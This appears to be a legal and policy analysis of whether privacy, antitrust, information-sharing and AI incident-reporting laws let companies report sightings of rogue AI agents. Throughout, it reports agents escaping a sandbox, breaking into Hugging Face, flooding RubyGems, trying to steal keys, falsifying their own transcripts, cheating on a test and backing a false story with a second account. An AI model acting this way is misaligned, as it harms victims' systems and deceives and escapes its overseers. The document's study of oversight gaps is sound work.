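The Act carries no criminal penalty for improper disclosure, but customers can sue. It does not apply to an agent that a developer runs for itself, because no customer is involved, so OpenAI did not need a customer's permission to publish what its agents did on the German wiki. An attacked company can also describe an intruder from its own logs, as long as it leaves out its users' private data.

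The Act is less clear about a customer's conversations with an AI model. It protects material that a company holds for storage or processing only if the company is not allowed to read it for other purposes. Some developers' terms allow other uses, such as improving their models, so these conversations may have less protection than files on a rented server.

### European law and contracts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including many network addresses, and a company needs a legal basis to share it with anyone. The most useful basis is usually "legitimate interests", under which the company weighs its reason for sharing against the person's privacy. Network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities are both recognised as legitimate interests in the regulation's preamble.

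A European host could therefore often report a suspicious account to the police on its own initiative, whereas the Stored Communications Act would usually forbid an American host from doing so. The European host would have to limit the report to what was necessary, and other laws on the secrecy of communications might still protect the contents. Sending the data to the United States would be subject to further conditions. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so companies have good reason to be careful.

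Information about an AI agent is not personal data unless it also relates to a person, but a host that isn't sure who is behind an account should assume that a person is. Replacing names with codes may make the data easier to share. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The host would still have to follow the rules on personal data when it sent the data.

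Contracts can forbid disclosures that the law allows. Cloud firms commonly promise to keep customers' data confidential, with exceptions for legal demands and for preventing fraud or abuse. Hospitals and banks may negotiate stricter terms. A provider could add a clause allowing it to report accounts that seem to run without human supervision. Customers' acceptance of the clause might also satisfy the Stored Communications Act's consent exception, although a court could require clearer agreement than one line in a long contract. If only one provider added such a clause, it might lose customers who care about privacy, so providers have some reason to wait for one another.

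### An account with nobody behind it

Suppose an American GPU rental firm suspects that a customer paying $384 a day is an AI agent with no person behind it. The customer hasn't attacked anyone, and the firm wants to tell the FBI.

The firm might argue that an agent has no privacy to protect. Federal communications law counts only people and organisations as "persons", so an agent could not sue over the disclosure. The Act also protects contents on a rented computer only when the provider holds them on behalf of a subscriber or customer. If nobody were behind the account, the firm probably would not be violating anyone's rights. No court seems to have ruled on this.

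The difficulty is that the firm would rarely be sure. In the earlier illustration of a detector for cloud accounts, only one alert in 112 was correct, so a firm that reported every alert would disclose the records of 111 lawful customers for each rogue agent. The same suspicious records could also come from several kinds of account:

| What is behind the account | Who is probably the protected customer |
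|---|---|
| A lawful business that automates its work | The business |
| An agent that uses a shell company | The shell company, even if nobody works there |
| An agent that has taken over a real customer's account | The real customer |
| An agent that opened a new account in a stolen name | Unclear, and possibly nobody |
| An agent that opened an account in an invented name | Possibly nobody |

If the agent has taken over an existing account, the firm can ask the real customer to consent to disclosure, and the customer would probably be glad to. A new account in a stolen name is harder, because the person named never signed up and may have no power to consent. The firm should still contact her, because she can report the identity theft to the police, who can then demand the account's records.

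People who correspond with an AI agent may have rights even if the agent has none. For example, an agent doing freelance work would exchange emails with its clients. The Act's ban on disclosing stored messages applies whoever the recipient is, so the email provider could not publish the clients' messages just because they had unknowingly written to software.

The rental firm still has some lawful options. If its contract allows, it could give the account's records to a researcher or another rental firm. It could tell the FBI about the general pattern without identifying the account. It could also copy the machine's disk before wiping it for the next customer, so that the evidence survives until someone obtains a warrant.

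### Telling competitors

Competition law applies when a rental firm shares a sighting with another, because it forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can have the same effect as agreeing to fix prices. If two rental firms both charge $2 an hour for a GPU, each may be afraid of losing customers if it raises its price. But if one learns that the other will charge $2.50 from next month, it can safely do the same. Customers of both firms would then pay 25% more, although neither firm had promised the other anything.

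In April 2014, the US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat data was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They reasoned that the data is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. Their test was whether an agreement makes companies more able or more inclined to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation.

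The agencies relied partly on a case from 2000, in which the Electric Power Research Institute asked for advice on a plan to exchange information about cyberattacks, some of it in real time. The Department of Justice did not intend to challenge the plan, which limited the exchange to physical and cyber security and banned discussion of prices, purchasing and future products. AI developers could adopt similar rules fairly easily, and some already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

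The 2014 statement gives companies no safe harbour or protection from liability, as the law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out, so a rival or customer could still sue. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew the general guidelines that the statement drew on. Its reasoning about technical data still seems sound, but lawyers now have less official guidance to cite.

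Applied to sightings of rogue agents, the same reasoning gives roughly these results:

| What a company tells a rival | Competition risk |
|---|---|
| The addresses an agent attacked from, its code or the flaw it exploited | Low |
| How an agent got past a monitor | Low, if the account leaves out product plans |
| Details of one suspect account | Fairly low, though privacy law and contracts still apply |
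| A list of all new customers | High |
| Prices or spare GPU capacity | High |
| An unreleased model's abilities and launch date | High |
| A proposal that both firms refuse the same customer | High, because it may be a boycott |

Unreleased models are the most awkward case, because many of the known incidents happened in testing. A developer that warns its rivals about a breakout may also reveal that it has a new model and how capable that model is. It could describe how the model escaped and leave out its name, size and launch date. But rivals might need to know roughly how capable the model was to judge whether their own models could do the same.

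EU law takes a similar approach. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and a single exchange about future prices can break this rule. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat prices, customers and future plans as sensitive, and combined or old data as less risky. A separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires governments to let companies share threat information voluntarily, but the sharing must still comply with competition and data protection law. A European company therefore has to judge for itself whether an exchange is legal.

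### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

American companies have had more protection since 2015, when Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA). It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", which describe or identify a threat, and "defensive measures" against a threat with one another and with the federal government. This permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides the Stored Communications Act. For example, if a rented server were attacking a hospital's computers, the 2015 Act would allow the provider to give the FBI the server's address, which the older law would usually prohibit.

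The company must be acting for a cybersecurity purpose, and before sharing, it must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. If an agent attacked from an account in a stolen name, the provider could share the server's address but might have to remove the name.

Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules, including those on how to send information to the government. Rivals also don't violate federal antitrust law by exchanging indicators. This exemption is stronger than the 2014 statement because it is in a statute, but it doesn't cover prices, customer lists, boycotts or plans for future competition.

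The Act's protection covers sharing information about an incident, but not the incident itself. If OpenAI had shared indicators from the Hugging Face attack, the Act might have protected it from a lawsuit over the sharing, but California could still have sued over the attack. The U.S. Code also leaves contracts in force, so a provider that has promised a customer complete confidentiality could have trouble relying on the Act.

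#### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act is in force as of early December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed on 1 October 2025, and six weeks later Congress extended it to the end of January (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It then lapsed again (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress revived it until 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

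Business groups and the Trump administration support a longer renewal. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for ten more years, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate's does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

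The renewal in early 2026 was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to the lawyer Jacqueline Brown. Companies that kept sharing through the first lapse seem to have regained their protection, but they could not have counted on that at the time. During the lapse, the law firm Goodwin (2025) advised companies to reconsider how much risk to accept when sharing sensitive indicators, especially "early-stage or borderline signals". A suspicion that a customer is a rogue agent would nearly always be an early-stage or borderline signal.

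It is unclear how much damage another lapse would do. In *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, Daniel (2025) expected considerable harm to cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that companies might become less willing to share, and even that the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. The second warning seems too strong, since security companies mostly work with their customers' consent. Cloud and internet providers would be affected most directly, because they would again need an exception in the Stored Communications Act to tell the government about a particular customer's server.

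#### Which traces of an agent qualify

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. However, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) section defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker, so if an AI agent breaks into a server, the traces should qualify just as they would if a person had done it.

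The definition excludes an action that only violates consumer terms of service. More importantly, it does not cover an agent that harms no computer system. The table applies the definition to the kinds of traces that rogue agents have left or might leave.

| Trace | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in Artifactory | Yes | It is a security vulnerability |
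| Messages that try to trick a software project into accepting malware | Yes | They show a method of deceiving a legitimate user |
| The addresses that control a network of hijacked machines | Yes | They identify unauthorised remote control |
| Thousands of junk packages on RubyGems | Probably | The flood forced the registry to suspend sign-ups |
| The agents' messages on the German wiki | Arguable | They altered the site, but OpenAI disputed that this was hacking |
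| Which model an attacking agent ran | Arguable | It may be an attribute of the threat |
| A false name on a GPU account | Probably not by itself | It may only break the terms of service |
| An account that spends all its freelance income on GPUs | No | It harms no system |
| An agent that copies itself to a server it has paid for | No | It has permission to use the server |

Companies may find it harder to share evidence that an attacker is an agent than evidence of the attack itself. An indicator must be information that is "necessary to describe or identify" a method, a vulnerability or another feature of the threat. A defender needs to know the attacker's address and the flaw it exploited, but can usually block the attack without knowing whether a person was directing it. A company could reasonably argue that an agent's speed and persistence are part of the threat, but a cautious lawyer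 might remove those details.

The Act is therefore most useful for reporting agents that break into other people's computers, which are also the agents that victims and security companies are most likely to notice. A self-sustaining agent that worked for its money and paid its bills would leave almost no information that qualified for sharing under the Act. The rental firm's suspicion about its $384-a-day customer would fall outside the 2015 Act, so the 1986 rules would determine what the firm could tell others.

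### Whether companies overestimate the law

American law lets companies share more than they might assume. The main restriction is that cloud and email providers usually can't voluntarily give a particular customer's records to the government, or a customer's messages to anyone, unless an exception or the 2015 Act applies. Banks also have their own secrecy rules for suspicious activity reports. But developers can publish what their own agents did, attacked companies can describe their attackers, and competitors can compare technical evidence if they don't discuss prices, customer lists or product plans.

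Nobody seems to have measured how often companies misunderstand what the law lets them share. In 2014 the US government thought the problem serious enough to publish both the antitrust statement and the paper on the Stored Communications Act. When the 2015 Act lapsed, Morrison Foerster wrote in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* that the expiry had "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing. These publications suggest that companies and their advisers were uncertain about the law, but not necessarily that they misunderstood it.

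Confidentiality law does not seem to be why companies stayed quiet in the known cases of 2026. Customer privacy did not prevent OpenAI from contacting the German wiki's host. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried that admitting an incident would lead to lawsuits or trouble with regulators, but that is different from being forbidden to disclose it. Developers can also report a customer's misuse of their models, as Anthropic did when it announced the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025. Anthropic said it had also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

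Caution can also make sense for a company that understands the law perfectly, because sharing too much risks a lawsuit, while the 2015 Act neither requires sharing nor makes a company liable for declining to share. In the earlier illustration, a GPU rental firm would disclose a customer's agent only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. If its lawyers estimate that the risk of a privacy lawsuit adds $500,000 to the $1 million cost of disclosing, the threshold rises to 75%. Clear official guidance on suspected agents could remove much of that extra cost, but the agencies' 2014 papers on threat data came out before companies had to consider whether a customer was a person or an AI agent.

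## Whether mandatory reporting laws would capture a sighting

Privacy and competition law determine what a company may tell others about a rogue agent. A few newer laws require model developers to report AI incidents to a government, but they don't apply to other companies, such as a cloud firm or bank that spots an agent. Developers only have to report a sighting if it meets the law's definition of a reportable incident, and the best-known incident of 2026 apparently didn't meet California's.

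### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that discovers a "critical safety incident" involving one of these models has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

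The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Follow-up reports are optional. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, so an event that falls outside one law's definition falls outside all three. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The Act's duties are due to start in January 2027, and a new state office called DIGIT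 will monitor incidents and enforce the Act.

The shared definition has four categories:

| Event | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's files without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
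| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception |

The first three categories include harm in their definitions, so a developer would not have to report a loss of control if its model copied itself to a stranger's server and hurt nobody. The harm requirement is partly the result of a political compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener and signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

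Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a respectable argument for a narrow law. It argues that experts still lack agreed standards for dangerous AI behaviour, and that the law should produce information for better rules later. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a state does not need a reporting law to learn that 50 people have died. This seems a decisive objection to making harm a condition for reporting when the law's purpose is to gather information.

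#### The fourth category and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception category could cover it. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's requirements in July and were unsure whether the attack met any of them. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on a test, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this. Investigators have since found that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

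The law's exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED nonetheless reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths. The requirement is also circular, because a developer must judge how much the risk has grown before it has to send the report that would help the state judge the same thing.

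California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had talked to law enforcement and other authorities, but SB 53 apparently did not require it to.

Even if an incident clearly qualified, the penalty would give a large developer little reason to report it. California can fine a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for each violation. In the earlier illustration, a firm disclosed an incident only if the chance of discovery was above 25%. Adding $1 million to the cost of being caught lowers that threshold to 24.9%.

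### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, explains that this definition fits general-purpose models badly. Legislators wrote it for finished AI products and added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in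 that only exposed data might not count.

The Commission has tried to close this gap through interpretation. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model as a serious incident, and list cyberattacks and a model's theft of its own files as examples. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has a similar provision. OpenAI has signed the Code. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI considers them the most authoritative reading available. It argues that they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

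The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The report must describe the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and, as far as the developer knows it, the root cause. That is much more than California requires. The AI Office could share some of this information with American regulators if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

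European fines are also large enough to affect whether a company discloses. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. In the same illustration, a fine of that size for concealment would lower the threshold for disclosing from 25% to 10%.

The Act covers models on the EU market but less clearly covers models a company uses only internally, so an attack by internal models alone might go unreported. This could have been a problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. But the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. An incident can qualify even if a model led to it only indirectly, so LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the attack under the Act and that a proper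 report would have had to cover the internal model too.

#### What OpenAI told the AI Office

According to LawAI, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not the RubyGems flood. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the German wiki.

These choices do not match the seriousness of the incidents. The wiki agents mostly posted what looked like spam, while some of the RubyGems agents tried to steal users' access keys. LawAI suggests legal uncertainty may partly explain the omission. OpenAI may also not have known that its agents were behind the flood until outside researchers traced it in September, in which case no reporting deadline would have started before then.

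A case at Anthropic shows how much time can pass before a reporting deadline starts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of the company's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the tip had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic detected it, so a report about two months after the event could have met the deadline. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours would save less than two weeks, whereas better monitoring could save most of the two months.

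### General cybersecurity rules

Other laws require organisations to report cyberattacks whoever the attacker is. They mostly put the duty on the victim.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Operators in critical infrastructure sectors, once the final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other federal agencies |
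| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud firms | An incident with a significant effect on their services | A warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, a final report a month later | A national authority or response team |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the United States | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public |

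The American infrastructure law would cover the most victims, but companies have no duty to report under it until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it and then aimed for May 2026.

Securities rules would not have required a report in either of the main 2026 cases, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were private companies in July and a nonprofit runs RubyGems. A listed company has to describe an attack and its likely effect on the business, but it doesn't have to say what kind of attacker was responsible.

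Victims also report what they think happened. If RubyGems had filed a report within 72 hours, it would presumably have blamed a human attacker. The authority would have learned of the attack four months before the public learned of OpenAI's role, but would have had no reason to classify it as an AI incident. A victim's report would be more useful if the authority could reopen it later and compare it with a developer's report.

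### Five test cases

The table applies all these rules to two real incidents and three hypothetical ones.

| Case | Three state AI laws | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | General cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably no duty | OpenAI probably had to report | Hugging Face might have to report as the victim |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems | Probably no duty | Arguable; it depends on how serious the breach was and which models took part | Probably no duty for a small nonprofit |
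| A cloud firm suspects that a customer is an unknown agent | No duty | No duty | No duty unless the agent harms the firm's own systems or services |
| A bank suspects the same | No duty | No duty | No duty, though it may have to file a suspicious activity report |
| An agent runs on an open-weight model whose developer is unknown or defunct | Nobody has a duty | Nobody has a duty | Victims may have a duty |

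The cloud firm in the third row could still report voluntarily. California's office accepts reports from any member of the public, although it only has to review those from developers. But the Stored Communications Act would usually limit an American cloud firm to describing the general pattern, which would give the office little to investigate. NIS2 invites voluntary reports of threats and near misses, so a European cloud firm would have a clearer way to report.

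The laws are slightly more likely to capture a sighting if the agent runs on an open-weight model with a known developer. If the model is large enough, its developer may have to report an incident it discovers. But the developer would usually learn of the incident only from the news or a victim. It may also be in a country whose government won't help California or the Commission enforce a fine.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a similar criticism of New York's law. They recommend extending incident reporting to companies that deploy and host models as well as those that train them. They also recommend judging a system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where people use it, not just by the computing power used in training. These criteria would suit self-sustaining agents much better, since a small model with a bank account and a hacking tool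 may be more dangerous than a huge one that only answers questions.

### Proposed repairs

California has moved furthest towards changing its definition of a critical safety incident. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September 2026, asked state officials to study, among other things, extending that definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The officials' recommendations, released two months later, include broader incident reporting, independent safety testing and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

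The executive order cannot change SB 53, so the old definition still applies in early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

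LawAI has proposed the most detailed amendments, which would require developers to report any unauthorised access to an unreleased model's files, any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers can observe all of these events, so they would not have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including small ones and those still in training.

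Several of LawAI's other amendments deal with what happens before and after a report:

- Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.
- They would keep evidence of an incident for five years.
- The state could demand records and testimony, and examine the systems involved with outside experts.
- It could confidentially warn other developers about a shared weakness, which SB 53 does not provide for.

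The first amendment is especially important because developers would have to report only the incidents they discover, so a broader reporting duty alone would give them a reason not to look.

#### OpenAI's request

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the definition of a serious incident is narrow, because the conduct must be capable of bypassing a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information.

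OpenAI's definition would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might cover the attempted theft of RubyGems users' keys, but probably not the German wiki incident, where the agents edited public pages. It would also leave out an agent that broke out of its test environment without affecting anyone else's systems. OpenAI saw that kind of behaviour in May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so its definition would have excluded a warning that could have helped to prevent the attack.

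#### The FRONTIER Act and federal guidance

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Loss of control would count even if it harmed nobody. Unauthorised access to a model's files would also count, as would a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception.

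The bill would also override the incident reporting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws. That would spare developers filing several versions of the same report, but the bill gives Commerce no power to demand documents when a report is incomplete. If Congress passed it unchanged, the country would have a better definition, but California would lose the chance to add its own investigators. The bill does not seem to have become law by early December, and if it is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

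The federal government has relied on voluntary reporting. In October, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and began designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told it to take, whether or not this causes outside harm. The guidance also covers near misses, but not cases where the main cause is an outsider who tricked the agent.

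The table compares the proposals on three of the test cases.

| Proposal | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Unknown agent at a cloud firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI's amendments | Must report | Probably must report | No duty |
| OpenAI's request | Serious incident | Arguable | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably must report | Probably must report | No duty, but anyone may report |
| Federal guidance | Voluntary report | Probably a voluntary report | Not covered |
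| Matias and Zhang's proposal | Should report | Should report | The firm might have a duty |

Only the last proposal would put a duty on the cloud firm, and it is the least developed. Lawmakers would have to decide how sure the firm must be before it reports. If they required a report of every suspicion, the state could receive more than 100 reports about lawful customers for each one about a rogue agent, judging by the earlier example of a detector. They could instead require a report only when the firm had suspended an account for an attack and could not establish that any person was responsible. They would also need to add an exception to the Stored Communications Act for these reports.

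### Objections to wider reporting

Darren Kimura, an AI company's chief executive, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that smaller competitors may lack the systems and money to meet the requirements OpenAI wants. This worry is reasonable for continuous monitoring, which OpenAI says has been expensive and has delayed its research. It is a much weaker objection to reporting, because a developer that has already investigated an incident can describe it in a few pages.

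Trivial reports could also overwhelm the state, but the workload seems manageable as long as only developers must report. Suppose ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI has allegedly admitted to California in total. If the state spent two hours on each, it would need 1,600 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Near misses could multiply that several times, but developers could send the minor ones in a quarterly batch. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports for many less urgent events, partly so that engineers can deal with an incident before they write about it.

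The harder problem is that an honest report can be used against the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers would therefore prefer a short, plain report.

Lawmakers could limit how a report can be used against whoever files it, without removing liability for the incident. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure keeps the reports it requires out of evidence in court but leaves victims free to sue using other evidence. The European Code is weaker, providing only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI raises the possibility of a broader safe harbour, like the one in aviation, that would shield people from sanctions if they report. That might be too generous for a developer whose agents had broken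 into a hospital, but it would suit near misses, where there is no victim to compensate.

### Protection for employees who report

A wider definition of "critical safety incident" would also help employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, which includes a violation of SB 53. At present, an employee who knows that a developer has kept quiet about a harmless break-in may have no violation to report. If the definition covered such break-ins, the developer's failure to report one would be a violation.

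Employees would still need to choose carefully whom they report to. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety staff for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research for their review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

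SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to an outside evaluator or a journalist. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let an employee report an incident to the Commerce Department but includes no protection against being fired for it.

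## Who could collect and compare sightings

The new laws would send a developer's report about a rogue agent to officials in Sacramento or Brussels. A bank's suspicion would go to FinCEN, and a victim's complaint would probably go to the police. None of these offices would normally see what the others had received. A clearinghouse could help by doing six things:

1. Receive reports from every kind of observer, including cloud firms, banks, victims and developers.
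2. Keep the reports confidential.
3. Use a common format, so that its staff can compare a bank's report with a developer's.
4. Match reports that describe the same agent.
5. Check whether the reports are true.
6. Warn others who may be at risk.

The fifth is harder than usual with AI agents because an agent could send a clearinghouse false reports, just as an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test used a second account to back up its own story.

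### The match that solved the Hugging Face case

According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies' investigations were connected on 20 July 2026 by two stolen credentials, the agents' outside storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

A clearinghouse might have made the match up to a day earlier if OpenAI had reported the server's hostname on 19 July, the day of the alert that started its full response, and Hugging Face had already reported the same hostname.

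Other organisations also had evidence, including the service that hosted the storage account and the cloud company Modal. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the agents had got into a Modal customer's account. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents were already looking for flaws in Hugging Face's site in May. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have linked that activity to the company at the time.

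Three matching details helped, because a single match can easily be a coincidence. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports a year, which makes about 50 million possible pairs. If unrelated reports share a certain kind of detail once in every 10,000 pairs, matching on that detail alone would produce about 5,000 false matches. Requiring a match on a second, independent detail that is equally rare would reduce the expected number to 0.5.

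Matching sightings also gets harder if observers report to different places. If there were five collectors and each observer chose one at random, two observers of the same agent would have a 20% chance of choosing the same collector. With three observers, there would be a 52% chance that at least two chose the same one. The collectors could fix this by comparing their reports, but they would need a common format.

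### What a shared report should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. These records would help them work out why an agent misbehaved, but usually only the developer or operator has them. A report meant for matching sightings needs simpler details that a bank or a rental firm can also supply.

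| Field | Example | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| First and last times seen, in UTC | 11 to 13 July, for the Hugging Face break-in | Everyone |
| Network addresses and hostnames | OpenAI's Artifactory server | Cloud firms, victims, developers |
| Accounts on outside services | The agents' storage account | Victims, developers, the services |
| Fingerprints of files and stolen credentials | The two stolen Hugging Face credentials | Victims, developers, security companies |
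| Usernames and distinctive text | "oai" in the names of RubyGems packages | Registries and websites |
| Payment and device identifiers | One device that opened accounts at eight banks | Banks, payment processors, analytics firms |
| Suspected model, with reasons | The model name an agent gave to a decoy | Security companies, developers |
| Signs that a person was or was not in charge | Several weeks without a new order | Developers, decoy model servers |
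| What evidence survives, and until when | Logs that expire after 30 days | Everyone |
| A contact, and who may see the report | The clearinghouse only | Everyone |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or password. Two companies can compare fingerprints to learn that they have the same stolen password without showing it to each other. This is safe for long random passwords but not for network addresses. The older internet numbering system has fewer than 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone could quickly calculate all their fingerprints and find the one that matches. The clearinghouse would therefore have to protect addresses by limiting who could see them.

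The field for surviving evidence may be the most useful one when a match comes late. The RubyGems flood took 123 days to trace. A clearinghouse that knew when each company's logs would expire could ask for a copy before then.

### The existing candidates

As far as the public record shows, no single body receives sightings from cloud firms, banks and developers, though several do part of this work.

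| Body | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports to it | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Running since 2020 | Anyone, though most entries rely on news stories | More than 1,300 incidents |
| OECD's incident monitor | Running | Nobody; software collects news stories | Thousands of entries |
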